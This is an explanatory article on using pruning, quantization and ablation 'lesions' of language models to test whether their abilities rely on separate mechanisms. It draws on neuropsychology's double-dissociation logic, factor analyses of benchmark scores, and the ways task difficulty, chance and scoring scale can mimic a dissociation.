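# Lesion, pruning and quantization studies as tests of whether language model abilities are separate

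## How language models are damaged, and what a single shared ability would predict

In a lesion study of a language model, researchers deliberately damage a trained model and measure which of its abilities suffer. The term comes from neuropsychology, where a lesion is an area of injured brain tissue. Clinicians learned much about how the mind is organized from patients who had lost one ability and kept another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer factual questions, do arithmetic, translate and write code. Developers train one network to predict the next piece of text, rather than building a separate module for each task, and these abilities appear during training. Whether the abilities rely on common machinery inside the network or on parts that can fail separately is an open question, and lesions are one of the few ways to test it experimentally.

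Much of the evidence is a by-product of making large models cheaper to run. Engineers delete parts of a model and store the rest at lower precision, then check how much its performance drops on a range of tests. In other studies, a researcher switches off one small component and looks for a task the model can no longer do well.

### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. One example is Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of 4,096 numbers, called a vector, for each token. This prompt has five tokens, one per word. Every later step adds to these five vectors.

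The additions happen in 32 layers, one after another, each with two stages. The attention stage moves information between tokens. It has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head assigns percentages to that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. For example, when updating the vector for "is", the last token, a head in one of the middle layers might put 80% of its weight on "France". That vector, which the model will use to predict the next word, then contains the information that the sentence is about France.

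In the feed-forward stage, each token's vector passes through 11,008 neurons. Roughly, a neuron multiplies each of the vector's 4,096 numbers by a separate weight, sums the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the vector. For example, a neuron might be active when the vector encodes both "capital" and "France", and its pattern might point towards "Paris", though in real models it usually takes many neurons to do this. After the last layer, the software compares the final vector with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and "Paris" comes out as the most probable continuation.

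Each layer adds the outputs of its heads and neurons to the vector it receives. A researcher can therefore remove a whole layer, a single head or a single neuron and the model still runs, because the vector continues through the model without that contribution.

Mixture-of-experts models split the feed-forward stage further. Each layer holds several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Experts are natural targets for a lesion because most of them are unused on any given token.

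All these parts use weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Llama 2 7B has about seven billion of them. The model computes its activations anew for each prompt. Pruning and quantization change the weights, while ablation usually changes the activations.

### Ablation, pruning and quantization

Ablation switches off a chosen part of a model by overwriting its output, and the choice of replacement value can affect whether that part looks essential. Suppose one number in a head's output is 5.4 on the France prompt and averages 5.0 over ordinary text. Zero ablation writes 0, which removes the head's information but also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation writes 5.0, which keeps the typical level and removes only what varied with the prompt. A third method writes the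 value the head produces on another prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". If that value is 5.1, the lesion changes only what distinguishes France from Italy and preserves what the prompts share, including the information that the question is about capitals.

Pruning permanently deletes weights by setting them to zero. Its dose is the sparsity, the share of weights deleted. Methods differ in which weights they delete and whether they adjust the rest, so two models at 50% sparsity may be damaged quite differently. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda (2023) multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, measured on a sample of text, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. For a neuron with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 on inputs of typical size 0.1 and 2, magnitude pruning deletes the 0.3. Wanda's scores are 0.09 and 0.6, so it deletes the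 0.9, which was contributing less. SparseGPT (2023) deletes weights and then adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. With *b* bits there are at most 2^*b* distinct values, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The table shows this rounding for a weight of 0.42 in a group whose values run from −1 to 1. At 16 bits, the precision in which developers commonly publish their models, the storable values are closer together near zero. The other rows use the simplest evenly spaced grid.

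| Bits per weight | Gap between storable values | 0.42 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.4199 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.417 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |

At 4 bits, this weight happens to lie near a storable value; a weight of 0.5 would be off by 0.071. Practical schemes fit a separate grid to each small group of weights, so their errors are smaller than the table suggests. They still introduce a small error in nearly every weight, and that error grows steeply at the lowest bit-widths.

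### Why anyone suspects a single ability

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation coefficient measures how strong this tendency is for a pair of tests. It is close to 1 if the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, and close to 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" as the reason.

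Factor analysis is the method that grew out of his proposal. It asks whether a few unobserved quantities, the factors, can reproduce a whole table of correlations. With a single general factor, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

score(*i*, *j*) = λ(*j*) × *g*(*i*) + remainder,

where *g*(*i*) is the model's standing on the factor and λ(*j*), the loading, says how closely test *j* follows it. On standardized scores a loading is simply the correlation between the test and the factor, and if nothing else links two tests, their correlation is the product of their loadings: tests that load 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance (the spread of its scores across models) for which the factor accounts, and the average of these squares gives the percentage that studies report. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets this model against its opposite,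 in which every benchmark measures an ability of its own and all correlations between benchmarks are zero, and describes the latter as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% usually found in human studies. A mathematics test had the highest loading on this factor, 0.96.

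However, a model with only the general factor fit the data poorly. The fit became acceptable only after Ilić and Gignac added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowed an extra link within each of three pairs of tests. The set of tests was also narrow. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three knowledge scores among them correlated at 0.98 or more, which makes them nearly identical measurements. Ilić and Gignac suspect that this similarity inflated the 66%.

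*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on a different set of 27 tasks and found three factors. The average correlation between tasks was lower, at 0.56. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modeling, meaning plain next-word prediction (31%), and reasoning (17%). Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse next-word prediction (−0.50). The statistical fit was weak because there were barely more models than tasks, as the paper acknowledges, but a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples found much the same three groups.

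More recent models look more uniform again. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and use of software tools. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every loading lay between 0.77 and 0.94. But that factor may not extend to everything the models can do. The paper also gave ten models a picture-based reasoning test adapted from human psychology, and their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but, like the comparison between the other two studies, the result suggests that how general the factor looks depends on which tests are included.

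### What a correlation between models leaves open

A developer with more money trains a larger model on more and better text, which raises every score, whether or not the abilities behind the scores share any machinery. Similarly, kitchen size correlates with the number of bathrooms across houses because expensive houses have more of both, but a burst pipe in the bathroom still leaves the kitchen usable.

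Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how much of the general factor may be budget of this kind. On 19 reasoning and language tasks, a standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors together explained. Model size, measured by number of weights, accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains a good part of the general factor but not all of it. The single factor also depended on how the scores were scaled. When Kearns used a scale that allows for guessing and for ceilings, two factors of similar strength replaced it, whether or not the analysis included model size.

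Release date can also make benchmark scores correlate, because later models are generally better. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and found that one dimension explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after he removed the trend over time. He calls the small sample provisional. He also distinguishes a general factor that comes from a shared mechanism from one that comes from overlapping training text or from later models being better. Correlations alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Krakauer also cites a rival to Spearman's account, Godfrey Thomson's 1916 argument that positive correlations don't require a general ability. If the mind consists of very many small processes and each test draws on a large sample of them, any two tests will share some processes, and their scores will correlate.

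Factor analysis can also miss a mechanism that every task depends on, because it only detects differences between models. If every model had an equally good mechanism for tracking word order, and every task depended on it, the mechanism would add nothing to the correlations between tasks, but destroying it would ruin performance on all of them.

Comparing damaged copies of a single model avoids most of the problems of comparing different models. Two damaged copies of Llama 2 7B have the same training text, release date and original size, and differ only in the damage, which the researcher chose. Burnell and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for their small sample, in which researchers would ablate existing models and run each damaged version through the same benchmark as if it were another test-taker. This provides more data and, more importantly, lets researchers know what caused the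 differences between copies of the same model.

### Two predictions

Suppose a single shared ability underlies all the tasks. Each damaged copy of a model then keeps some amount of that ability, and its score on every task depends only on that amount. A copy with less of the ability scores lower on each task, or at best the same. Tasks can still fail at different speeds. Arithmetic may need more of the shared ability than translation does, and so collapse while translation has hardly declined. But the order in which tasks fail must be the same for every kind of damage. If arithmetic fails before translation when a researcher prunes the model, it must also fail first under quantization, layer removal, and the ablation of any set of heads. The damaged copies would also rank in the same order on every task, apart from ties and measurement noise.

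If the tasks run on separate mechanisms, the order in which they fail depends on which parts the researcher damages. One damaged copy of a model might still do most arithmetic but lose the ability to translate, while a copy missing different parts shows the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Differences in a single shared ability cannot produce it if more of that ability never makes a task worse.

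A reversal is strong evidence against a single shared ability, but a fixed order is only weak evidence for one, especially when the damage is spread over the whole network, because separate mechanisms can also fail in a regular sequence if one is more easily damaged than the other. If, as Thomson proposed, each task draws on thousands of small processes, some common to many tasks and some not, then light damage everywhere affects every task's processes in proportion, and the result may look just like the decline of one general ability. Damage concentrated on processes that one task needs and another does not would impair the first task more than the second. Pruning and quantization across the whole model are therefore the lesions most likely to make abilities appear unified, and targeted ablations are more likely to find a separation where one exists.

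## What single and double dissociations prove

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in a 1955 review. Researchers already knew that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell visual patterns apart. Suppose the same damage leaves a patient able to tell objects apart by touch. Teuber pointed out that the temporal lobes might still serve both senses, with vision failing first. Karl Lashley had reported something similar in rats. Destroying more than about 15% of the cortex, in any part, disrupted a rat's memory of a complex maze, while its memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half. Teuber's solution was to look for a second injury, elsewhere in the brain, that impairs touch and spares vision, because no injury should do that if vision is just more fragile than touch.

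From the 1960s, psychologists used the same reasoning to test theories of the mind, often with little interest in where the injury was. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives memory as an early example. The leading theory held that information passes through short-term memory on its way into long-term memory, so people with poor short-term memory should also struggle to form lasting memories. A patient known as HM fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. Patient KF contradicted it, because after a head injury he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he said this was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases shifted opinion towards theories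 in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

Shallice later wrote the standard analysis of such inferences, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). He complained that researchers had begun to treat explanations based on separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". Whether the inference is sound depends partly on the exact pattern of scores.

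### Patterns of scores

Suppose healthy people score between 90 and 100 on each of two tasks. A patient shows a classical dissociation if one score is in the normal range and the other is below it. In a strong dissociation, both scores are below normal, but one is much lower than the other. In a trend dissociation, both are below normal and the gap is smaller, though still too large to be due to chance. Any of these is a single dissociation if no patient shows the reverse pattern. Two patients with opposite patterns make a double dissociation.

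| Pattern | Patient A, task 1 | Patient A, task 2 | Patient B, task 1 | Patient B, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | 95 | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| Classical double dissociation | 95 | 40 | 35 | 96 |
| Strong double dissociation | 80 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| Trend double dissociation | 65 | 50 | 48 | 66 |
| Double dissociation without crossover | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

In the last row, A does better on task 1 than on task 2 and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both tasks. The patients could have lost different amounts of one shared ability, if task 1 withstands light damage and then collapses. For a double dissociation, Shallice therefore required A to do significantly better than B on task 1, and B to do significantly better than A on task 2. The three double dissociations above it in the table have this crossover, which a single shared ability cannot produce.

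The crossover matters more than whether any score is normal. This helps in studies of language models, which have no healthy population to compare with. The baseline is the intact model's score, and most lesions lower every score at least slightly.

Cut-offs for normality also cause errors. Under the conventional rule, a patient who scores 91 on one task and 89 on the other would count as dissociating if the cut-off lay between them, although the two scores are practically the same. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, proposed defining dissociations by statistical tests instead. In later simulations, Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, found that the conventional rule often detected dissociations in healthy people, and did even worse with patients who had equal deficits on both tasks. Error rates were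 acceptable when they also required an unusually large gap between the two scores. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that this gap is the only logically necessary criterion.

### A current example: logic without language

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults need language to reason logically. They tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, both had large injuries to the language areas of the left hemisphere and scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. For example, they had trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

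In one logic task, the men saw a list of numbers next to a transformed version of it. They had to work out the rule, such as adding 2 to every number, and apply it to new lists until they got four in a row right. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. In the second task, a standard intelligence test, they picked the missing piece of a visual pattern. They solved 25 and 26 of the 30 items, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

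Each man shows a classical dissociation in the same direction, with impaired language and intact logic. Kean and colleagues did not test anyone with the opposite pattern, so the scores alone could also mean that language is more fragile than logic. For that to explain the results, a decline in some shared ability would have to push grammar close to chance while leaving logic untouched. This is possible, but brain scans of 29 healthy adults make it less plausible. The researchers located each person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of nonsense words, and the sentences raised the signal by about 1.6%. Working out a rule raised the signal in those areas by about 0.3% compared with applying it. Harder logical arguments and harder visual patterns produced no significant increase over easier ones. Rule-finding and visual patterns strongly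 activated a different network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, which responds to many kinds of demanding task.

The case for separate systems therefore combines a one-way dissociation in two patients with evidence from other people about where the abilities are located in the brain. Kean and colleagues limit their conclusion to adults, since children might still need language to learn to reason. They also could not give the patients the purest test of deduction, because it consisted of sentences.

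### The premises, for patients and for models

Getting from two damaged patients to two separate mechanisms takes several assumptions.

Inferring separate abilities from dissociations assumes that damage only removes components. The psychologist Max Coltheart stated this as a rule that brain damage can take components away from the mind but cannot add new ones. Otherwise, a patient's odd performance might come from a new process that no healthy person has. Plain pruning comes close to meeting this assumption, but quantization does not, because it removes no part of the model. Ablation is in between, because zeroing an output can disturb later layers as well as remove information. The same tasks should therefore also fail when the researcher uses a different replacement value.

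The argument assumes that the rest of the system works as before. But brains recover and people find workarounds. S.A. had taken part in research for more than three decades, long enough to develop other ways of solving problems. Davies points out that a workaround is harmless to the argument if it only uses intact components in a new way, but is a problem if the system has reorganized. A language model's remaining weights stay fixed after a lesion unless someone trains it further, and a researcher can test it immediately. But the activity of the undamaged parts does change. For example, an ablation in layer 10 changes the input to layer 20, and therefore its output, even though layer 20's weights stay the same. This can hide the harm, if later layers make up for the loss, or spread it to tasks that never needed the missing part.

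**The tasks differ in one ability.** This is the weakest premise for language models, at least when researchers use standard benchmarks. A translation test and a mathematics exam differ in subject, but also in answer length, scoring method and often format. A lesion that stopped a model from answering with the letters A to D would make it fail every multiple-choice exam but spare translation, and might look like a loss of knowledge. Kean and colleagues matched their tasks more closely when they scanned people working through logical arguments. All the arguments began with a sentence like "If the block is large, then it is not yellow". In the easy version the next line was "The block is large", and in the hard version it was "The block is yellow", from which it follows that the block is not large. The wording hardly changes, so a difference between the two is probably due to deduction. Researchers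 can easily write thousands of matched prompts of this kind for a model, whereas S.A. worked through about four rules per session and G.S. about six.

**The argument assumes that all patients started with the same architecture.** For HM and KF, this means that their memories worked alike before their injuries, which nobody can check afterwards. This assumption has caused disputes in research on reading. Some patients who lose much of their knowledge of word meanings misread irregular words such as "pint", while others with similar damage read them perfectly. Plaut and colleagues proposed that people differ in how much they relied on meaning before the injury. Coltheart replied that the proposal was unfalsifiable.

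For copies of one language model, this premise holds. The researcher has the model's scores from before the damage and can restore it to apply a second lesion. The premise becomes doubtful again when a researcher generalizes to other models, because models from two developers may have equal scores but rely on quite different heads and neurons.

Coltheart also noted that brain injuries can reveal separate mechanisms only if those mechanisms are in at least partly separate places. If two mechanisms run through the same tissue, almost any injury will harm both, and researchers studying patients will not discover that there are two. The same could happen in a model whose neurons each take part in many different computations.

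### Double dissociations without modules

Even when these premises hold, a double dissociation can arise without separate modules. The best-known demonstration comes from a small neural network that David Plaut and Shallice built in 1993 to read words aloud. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined the effects of cutting the network's connections. The network took in the letters of a word, worked out the word's meaning, and produced a pronunciation from the meaning. It learned 40 words. One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning and produced a rough version of it. Another set looped between the meaning units and a group of "clean-up" units, which refined the rough version into the exact one.

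In Plaut's network, every word used both sets of connections, but deleting 20% of the first set mostly impaired abstract words, and deleting 70% of the second mostly impaired concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up loop helped them more and they depended less on the first pass. Human patients show the same two patterns. According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, one patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. The standard inference is that separate modules handle the two kinds of word, but that would be wrong for Plaut's network.

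Bullinaria replies that the disagreement over Plaut's result is mainly about the word "module". Plaut's network does have two parts with different jobs, and the two kinds of word rely on them to different degrees. A lesion study could correctly conclude this much, but it would be wrong to call one part the abstract-word system. A double dissociation is therefore compatible with several kinds of organization. The two tasks may have entirely separate systems, share some parts but not others, or, as in Plaut's network, use all the same parts in different proportions. Shallice added a case with no distinct parts. One patient may be blind in one spot of the visual field and another patient in a different spot, but this does not mean that each spot has its own module.

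Double dissociations may also arise by chance. Plaut found that the effect varied between lesions of the same size, and warned against relying on single cases. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* notes that damage to either set of connections in his network could produce either pattern. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that such cases may just be the two tails of a bell curve. In a 2006 study that Davies describes in detail, Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network, with a single route from input to output, to form English plurals and past tenses. They then made 13,720 damaged copies, deleting a random 1% of the connections in each. In 126 copies, regular verbs kept at least 95% of their original accuracy while irregular verbs fell to half or less, and one copy showed the reverse.

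That one copy forms a double dissociation with any of the 126 others. Two copies picked at random would form one only about 1.3 times in a million, but a researcher who tests all 13,720 copies and publishes the most striking pair will find one every time. The same risk exists for language models, where switching off thousands of attention heads one by one takes little compute.

Bullinaria argues that many of these reversals are artifacts of small networks. If a network has few units, a single unit can supply much of the signal for one answer and so act as a module. In his simulations, the reversals disappeared as he enlarged the network and spread each answer over more units. He estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units for its task before the results are reliable. Modern language models are much larger, with about 350,000 feed-forward neurons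 in Llama 2 7B, but they have also learned far more than a few thousand verbs, so it is unclear whether they have that much spare capacity.

Some double dissociations remain in larger networks. Bullinaria describes one that he considers valid, in a network where every unit contributes to everything. The network learned rare items that followed a general rule and common exceptions to it. The exceptions resisted damage because they were practiced often, and the regular items because they were consistent with the rule. How quickly each kind failed depended on whether he removed units or connections. Something similar could happen in a language model if pruning harms arithmetic before factual questions and quantization does the reverse. This would show that the tasks differ in more than one way, but not that they rely on different parts of the model.

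### The chip that played three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

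Some transistors were necessary for just one of the games, even though each transistor does a small generic job, such as helping to add two numbers. One game may fail without a transistor only because that game's program needs the job done at a point where the others don't. The usual reasoning would wrongly classify these as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. An earlier study, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, argues from systematic damage to a simple electrical system that a double dissociation will typically not reveal a system's modules even when it has them.

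Teuber distinguished whether a function depends on a region from whether the region does anything else. The chip experiment shows that Donkey Kong depends on that transistor and the other two games don't. It can't show whether the transistor is used only by Donkey Kong, because three games are a tiny sample of what the chip can run. Teuber's evidence had the same gap, as he had no data on whether the temporal lobes also help to distinguish sounds. In a language model, a set of neurons whose removal hurts only physics questions may do something that physics questions require more than the other tests in the study do. Adding more kinds of test reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that the neurons are specific to physics, as does examining what they respond to on ordinary text.

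### Best explanation instead of proof

Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, argue that looking for dissociations makes sense only if the mind is already known to be modular, so the search cannot test whether it is. They also found that modular theories of reading never settled on fixed criteria for a "pure" case, a patient with one damaged module and nothing else wrong. When a case looked impure, researchers could look for a purer one, and the list of modules kept growing.

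Davies agrees that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules, as networks like Plaut's show, but he denies that neuropsychologists need it to. Scientists in every field choose the best available explanation, and evidence can favor one theory without proving it. This also weakens the charge of circularity, since the theory that there is only one module is among the candidates and can turn out to be the best explanation. Nick Chater rejects double dissociation as a general method for uncovering the structure of the mind, but he takes a similar view of individual cases. He notes that even a single dissociation can count against a theory. For example, a patient may read real words well but be unable to read invented ones, which is hard to explain with some neural network models of reading.

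Davies works through the reasoning with an invented example. Theory 1 says that one system handles two tasks, and theory 2 says that there are two systems. The brain has only two places to injure, left and right. Under theory 1, the chance that two patients show a double dissociation is small, say 0.001. Under theory 2 there are two possibilities, which he treats as equally likely. If both systems are spread over the whole brain, the chance is again 0.001. If each has its own side, the chance is 0.1 when the patients have injuries on different sides and zero when they have injuries on the same side. Without knowing where the injuries are, the chance under theory 2 is

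½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255.

That is 25.5 times the chance under theory 1, so a double dissociation multiplies the odds in favor of two systems by 25.5. If scans show that the injuries are on different sides, the chance under theory 2 rises to 0.0505 and the multiplier to 50.5. Even with the larger multiplier, someone who started out thinking one system was 100 times as likely as two would still think it about twice as likely.

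Knowing the locations of the damage adds support only if the two patients' brains have the same layout. If there is an even chance that the second patient's systems are on the opposite sides from the first's, the multiplier drops back to 25.5. Copies of one language model always have the same layout, and the researcher knows exactly which parts were damaged, so the evidence from location counts in full.

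The 0.001 figure is right only if a single system rarely produces a double dissociation, which isn't true when the researcher searched for one. If searching through thousands of lesions would turn up a double dissociation in a single-system model half the time, the multiplier cannot exceed 2, however clean the result looks.

### What would support separate abilities in a model

Suppose a model scores 80% on arithmetic and 80% on translation. Switching off one set of 20 heads leaves it at 30% and 75%, and switching off another set of 20 leaves it at 76% and 35%. The scores cross over, so different amounts of one shared ability cannot explain them. On Davies's view, the result counts strongly for separate abilities only if a model with a single system would rarely produce it. The researcher can check much of this directly. They should choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure the scores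 on fresh ones, because otherwise the result may come from luck in the search. They should also test many random sets of 20 heads to see how often a gap this large arises by chance. The pattern should survive changes in what replaces the heads' output and in the format of the questions.

Further tests would show what the lesions have separated. If the first lesion also ruins the model's answers to questions about dates and computer code, the heads are not specific to arithmetic. They may handle numbers, or exact step-by-step work, but they are still separate from translation. If a third lesion ruins arithmetic and translation together, the two abilities also share some components, which the first two lesions left intact. Finding the same double dissociation in a separately trained model, even if different heads are involved, would suggest that the separation is not just an accident of one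 training run.

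## How task difficulty and scoring can imitate a dissociation

Most lesion studies of language models report only a single dissociation, in which one kind of damage hurts performance on one task more than on another. Often the simplest explanation is that the less affected task was easier, so the model could lose more of a resource both tasks need before it began to make mistakes on that task. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artifact.

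### One quantity, two very different losses

When a language model chooses between possible answers, it gives each a score. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and that of its closest rival. Suppose damage adds a random error to this gap, sometimes helping the right answer and sometimes hurting it. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and "noise" is their typical size (the standard deviation). The model still answers correctly unless the error wipes out the margin, so

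probability of a correct answer = Φ(margin / noise),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table gives the scores for an easy task, where every question has a margin of 3, and a hard one, where every question has a margin of 1.

| Noise | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 59.9% |

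Raising the noise from 0.5 to 2 costs the easy task about 7 points and the hard one about 29. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the damage had hit a mechanism that only the hard task uses. But a single quantity changed, and it changed equally for both tasks. (The formula never drops below 50%, because even a huge error helps the right answer half the time, so it only suits light to moderate damage.)

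Real damage follows this pattern only roughly. Wang and Bagci (2026) use the same reasoning in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, and in all eight of their models the tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier. However, *Bits or permutations* (2026) found that a wide margin gave less protection than the formula implies. The study measured how often a model's answer changed when the options of a multiple-choice question were reordered. At 16 bits, a model with 0.6 billion weights never changed its answer on the questions with the widest margins. At 4 bits, it changed its answer on those questions for 51% of the pairs of orderings, possibly because it had started to favor one position in the list, compared with 17% for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

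### Ceilings, floors and chance

Doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 lowers the easy task's score by only a tenth of a point. This is a ceiling effect, in which a score close to the maximum barely changes while the model loses its spare margin. In a floor effect, the score is already close to guessing and can't fall much further, so a lesion can seem to spare a task that the model could hardly do before the lesion.

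Ceiling effects can come from a benchmark's rules as well as from easy questions. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-service agents for a phone company. The benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls to software tools. Storing the weights of Google's Gemma-4-31B at 4 bits instead of 16 changed its final score from 66.7% to 65.4%, which is within the noise. But the share of its calls that went to tools not on its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. When they counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the two versions grew to 16.7 points.

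Guessing also shrinks the difference between the two tasks' losses. Suppose the tasks in the table have four answer options, and the model guesses at random whenever the noise wipes out its margin. It then gets a quarter of those questions right, so its score is 25% plus three-quarters of the score in the table. The same rise in noise now lowers the easy task's score by 5 points and the hard task's by 21, and the gap between the losses shrinks from 22 points to 16. The hard task's score falls by 29 points when the model writes its own answers but by 21 when it picks from a list, although the margins and the damage are identical.

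The usual remedy is to measure only what the model scores above chance. If *a*(0) is the intact model's score, *a*(*d*) its score at dose *d*, and κ the score from guessing, then

retention(*d*) = (*a*(*d*) − κ) / (*a*(0) − κ).

With four options, accuracy on the hard task falls from 98.3% to 76.9%, so its retention is (76.9 − 25) / (98.3 − 25) = 0.71. With written answers, where κ is zero, its retention is 69.1 / 97.7, also 0.71. The easy task's retention is 0.93 in both formats. Correcting for chance removes the effect of format but not of difficulty, so a gap in retention can still be a resource artifact.

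The formula also assumes that a model without the ability guesses evenly, which isn't always true. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the yes/no questions in a test. An intact model scores 85%, while a damaged model that answers "yes" to everything scores 60%. With κ set at 50%, the damaged model's retention is 0.29, although it has no ability left. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models' yes/no answers drifted towards the more common answer. Scores can also fall below chance. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned 30% of the neurons in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and tested it on choosing the right name. The pruned model was right 17.7% of the time. If there are two names to choose from, guessing gives 50% and retention is negative. The model was still processing the names, but the damage had reversed the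 effect of the heads that normally promote the right one.

### The choice of scale

Suppose the same damage lowers the scores on three four-option tests. Each common way of measuring the loss can pick out a different test as the most fragile. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.)

| Test | Intact | Damaged | Points lost | Relative loss | Log-odds lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
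| X | 98% | 94% | 4 | 4% | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Y | 70% | 58% | 12 | 17% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Z | 40% | 32% | 8 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Y loses the most points, Z loses the largest share of its score, and X loses the most on the log-odds scale because its error rate triples from 2% to 6%. The scoring format also affects the ranking. If Z required written answers, its retention would be 0.80, and Y would have the lowest retention of the three.

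Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the general problem using experiments on forgetting. Suppose recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. This doesn't show that people forget faster in the first condition, because recall is only an indirect measure of how much information is left in memory, and the curve that links the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves. Forgetting was faster in the first condition under two of them, equally fast under another, and slower under the last. If we know only that more information means better recall, the only differences we can interpret are crossovers, where the order of the conditions reverses.

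Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call the other differences removable because a change of scale can make them disappear. The difference between the easy and hard tasks in the noise example is removable. In percentage points, the hard task loses about four times as much as the easy one. On the underlying scale of margin divided by noise, the easy task falls from 6 to 1.5 and the hard one from 2 to 0.5, so the easy task loses three times as much. As a proportion of their starting values on that scale, both lose three-quarters.

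Such choices have affected published results. Wang and Bagci rechecked 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, either by correcting scores for chance or by comparing tasks with the same answer format. Nine shrank, vanished or reversed. One reversal involved a 7-billion-weight Mistral model that was given a longer prompt, with its weights unchanged. It lost 34 points on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems with written answers, and 20 points on the multiple-choice exams of MMLU. After correction for chance, it had lost 48% of its ability on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU. Two rankings held within one format, including a finding that harder mathematics problems fail first under quantization.

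### A test that survives a change of scale

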